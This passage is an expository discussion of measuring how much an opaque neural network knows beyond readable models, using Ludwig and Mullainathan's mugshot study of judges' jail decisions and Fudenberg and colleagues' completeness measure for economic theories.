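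On 9,604 cases outside the training data, the network, which used only the defendant's photograph, had an AUC of 0.625. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780. Guessing gives 0.5, so the photograph alone provides 0.125/0.280, or 45%, of the larger model's improvement over guessing. By explained variance, its share is about 27%. The paper bases its statement that the face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation on these figures. Neither share is unique to the photograph, because it also shows age and gender, which are in the other records. Both models predict the judge's behaviour, so a high score doesn't mean that a defendant is dangerous.

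Ludwig and Mullainathan then asked how much of the network's signal was already known. They collected the defendants' gender, age, race and skin tone, and had people rate the photographs for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, traits that earlier psychology research had linked to judgments of faces. Other participants guessed which of two defendants a judge had jailed. Together, these measures and guesses explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

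To put part of the rest into words, the researchers used the morphing method described earlier for ECGs:

1. A second network, trained to generate realistic police photographs, altered a face so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell while the face otherwise changed as little as possible.
2. Fifty-four people each saw 50 pairs of such faces and guessed which one had the higher predicted chance. They began close to chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs.
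3. The participants described the differences they had noticed. Nearly 40% of them mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.
4. Other people rated more than 32,000 real photographs for grooming, and these ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

The researchers then trained a new predictor on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were similar in grooming and skin tone, so that the new morphs would show a different feature. About 22% of participants' comments on these morphs referred to a wide or heavy face. Judges jailed defendants less often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The jail rate differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heaviness. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

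With both new features, the readable reference model explained 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the remaining 73% must be prediction error, which is unrelated to judges. A comparison based on the judges' actual decisions avoids this problem.

| Predictors of the judges' decisions | Explained variance (R²) |
|---|---|
| Previously known features | 0.0162 |
| Known features, people's guesses and the two new features | 0.0218 |
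| Network alone | 0.0331 |
| Network and everything in the second row | 0.0387 |

The network adds 0.0387 − 0.0218 = 0.0169 to the full readable reference, which is 51% of the 0.0331 that it explains alone. The reference therefore does not account for nearly three quarters of the variation in the network's predictions, but only about half of what those predictions explain about judges' decisions is missing from it. As with any such subtraction, the 51% may include some synergy. The calculation also assumes mostly straight-line relations between the features and the decisions, so part of the network's advantage may come from using features already in the reference in more complicated ways.

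Naming the rest could take a long time. The network's contribution beyond the previously known features was 0.0208, and including the guesses and the two new features reduced it by only about a fifth. Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two rounds because they wanted to show that the procedure worked, not to explain the judges' decisions completely. They leave open how many more rounds are possible, since matching pairs of defendants become harder to find as the list of features grows.

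They also tested whether professionals already knew what the network had found. Fifteen people who worked for a public defender's office or a legal aid society made 360 guesses about whom judges had jailed. Their guesses explained 1.65% of the variance in decisions, the network explained 1.66% in the same cases, and both together explained 3.38%. The professionals did about as well as the network, but the variance they explained was almost entirely different. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a list of named features can leave out much of what people know, including things they can't easily put into words.

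### Completeness

Economists face the opposite problem when a readable theory predicts badly. The theory may have missed a pattern, or the outcome may be mostly unpredictable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate these explanations by comparing the theory with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same inputs:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

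The naive error is the prediction error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. Completeness is 0% for a theory that does no better than this rule and 100% for one that captures everything predictable.

Their first example uses 8,906 answers from 179 Swiss university students, who put a price on each of 50 lotteries. The price was the smallest certain payment that they would prefer to the lottery. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout and has a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains, has an error of 67.38. That seems poor until one sees the lowest achievable error, which is 65.58. The researchers estimated it with a lookup table that predicts the average price given for each lottery. Completeness is therefore

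(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 = 95%.

Most of the remaining error comes from differences in the prices people give for the same lottery, which no theory can predict from the lottery alone. Sorting people into three groups by their answers to other lotteries reduced the lowest achievable error to 55.45. A theory can therefore be nearly complete for one set of inputs even though better inputs would improve its predictions.

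The next table includes two other tasks. In one, people choose among three actions in a game they have not seen before. In the other, people make up sequences of eight coin flips that are supposed to look random, and the goal is to predict the last flip from the first seven.

| Task | Readable model | Naive error | Model's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
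| Lottery prices | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Lottery prices | Prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games where no action is always worse than another | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where one action is much better against a random opponent | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Made-up coin flips | Best published theory tested | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
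| Made-up coin flips | Number of heads so far | 0.25 | 0.2464 | 0.2441 | about 60% |

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they think about their opponents. In these data, it always predicted the action that is best against a random opponent. This simple rule was 68% complete for some games and 97% for others, so completeness depends on both the theory and the cases researchers chose to test it on.

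A lookup table gives a good estimate of the lowest achievable error only if the same inputs occur many times. No two ECGs or photographs are identical, so an analyst would have to use a neural network's error instead. If the network misses some of the available information, the simple model will look more complete than it is. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several economic models are nearly complete on existing data, but that machine learning might beat them with more data.

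### Three measures of extra knowledge

The running example shows how much these approaches can differ. The next table gives the result of each approach for the version with independent errors. The achievable error is the error of an ideal predictor that has both signals.

| Approach | What counts as extra knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | O's unique information under BROJA | 0.253 bits |
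| Judges study, using bits in place of R² | What O adds to T | 0.358 bits |
| Completeness, using error rates | Share of the achievable improvement that T misses | 25% |
| Completeness, using bits | Share of the achievable improvement that T misses | 56% |

The first two results differ by 0.105 bits, which is the synergy. Ludwig and Mullainathan have reason to include it because they keep the known features.

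Completeness also counts everything that the best predictor adds to T, but it reports the share of the achievable improvement that T already provides. That share depends heavily on how errors are measured. T reduces the error rate from 50% to 20%, and the lowest achievable rate is 10%, so T is 75% complete. In bits, T provides 0.278 of the available 0.636 and is only 44% complete, because a predictor also scores better in bits for being more certain when it is right. If the analyst used O alone as the ceiling, instead of the two signals together, T would be 52% complete in bits.

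### Does "unexplained" mean "unexplainable"?

A pattern that a readable model misses may still be simple enough for people to understand. In the coin-flip data, the best of the published theories that Fudenberg and colleagues tested left 86% of the achievable improvement unexplained. A table with eight entries, one for each possible number of heads in the first seven flips, left only about 40%. The table captured a simple pattern that the theories had missed. With lotteries, replacing expected utility with prospect theory reduces the unexplained share from 89% to 5%, even though the data and the best predictor stay the same.

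Medicine has examples at different stages of this process. The network that predicts sudden cardiac death led researchers to a visible feature of the ECG, which they could then measure without the network. Ludwig and Mullainathan also mention a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, in which a network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. That study didn't identify the physical defects responsible, and the network's better predictions don't show whether someone could eventually describe those defects in a sentence.

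A reference can also close the gap without explaining much. The lookup table for lotteries is 100% complete by construction and its 50 entries are easy to read, but it can't predict the price of a new lottery. Flexible theories have a milder form of this problem. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that if a theory can fit almost any behaviour, its success on real data is little evidence for it. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits arbitrary synthetic behaviour. A restrictive theory may also fit real behaviour badly, so a good theory needs to score high on both measures.

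In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) tested how much of a theory's success comes from adjusting it to the data. Einsiedler returned to the experiment with 50 lotteries, but drew the theories' parameters from values that earlier studies supported instead of fitting them. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%. An analyst who compares an opaque model with a fitted readable one should therefore also check how well the readable model performs with parameters chosen in advance.

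Other problems make the gap too large. If every dog in a set of photographs is outdoors and every cat is indoors, a network can tell them apart by the background. The network would then seem to contain more information about dogs and cats than a readable model that describes only the animals, even though the background helps only in photographs with the same pattern. Ludwig and Mullainathan raise a similar possibility for police photographs, since places that jail more people might also use a different background. A shortcut like this may be easy to explain once someone notices it.

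Confounding is harder to detect. Judges hear from police, lawyers and sometimes relatives, and the network has none of this information. If grooming is related to something judges learn in court, the photograph can predict their decisions even if they ignore the defendant's appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the photographs for signs of mental illness and poverty, among other things, and the two new features still predicted decisions after accounting for these ratings. But ratings made from a photograph can't capture everything a judge hears.

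An experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers randomly varied how well-groomed and heavy-faced artificial faces looked, attached random criminal records, and asked participants whom they would jail. Participants were more likely to choose the less groomed and the less heavy-faced defendants, so appearance can affect such decisions by itself. However, the participants weren't judges, and the experiment tested only the two features that already had names, so it can't show whether the network's unnamed signal reflects appearance, a confounder or a shortcut.

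Testing on new data helps with some of these problems. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases, including all cases from the last six months, until a journal had accepted their paper. Their main findings held on these cases. However, the cases came from the same county, so the test would not have detected a shortcut specific to that county.

Even a real and lasting gap doesn't show that the remaining signal is unexplainable. The morphing procedure relies on people to name what they see, so, as Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge, it can't yield concepts that people don't already have. It also misses anything the image generator can't produce. If many more rounds with different participants and better generators found no new features, that would be some evidence that the remaining signal has no simple description. But both of the two rounds found something new, which suggests that there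 are more features to name.
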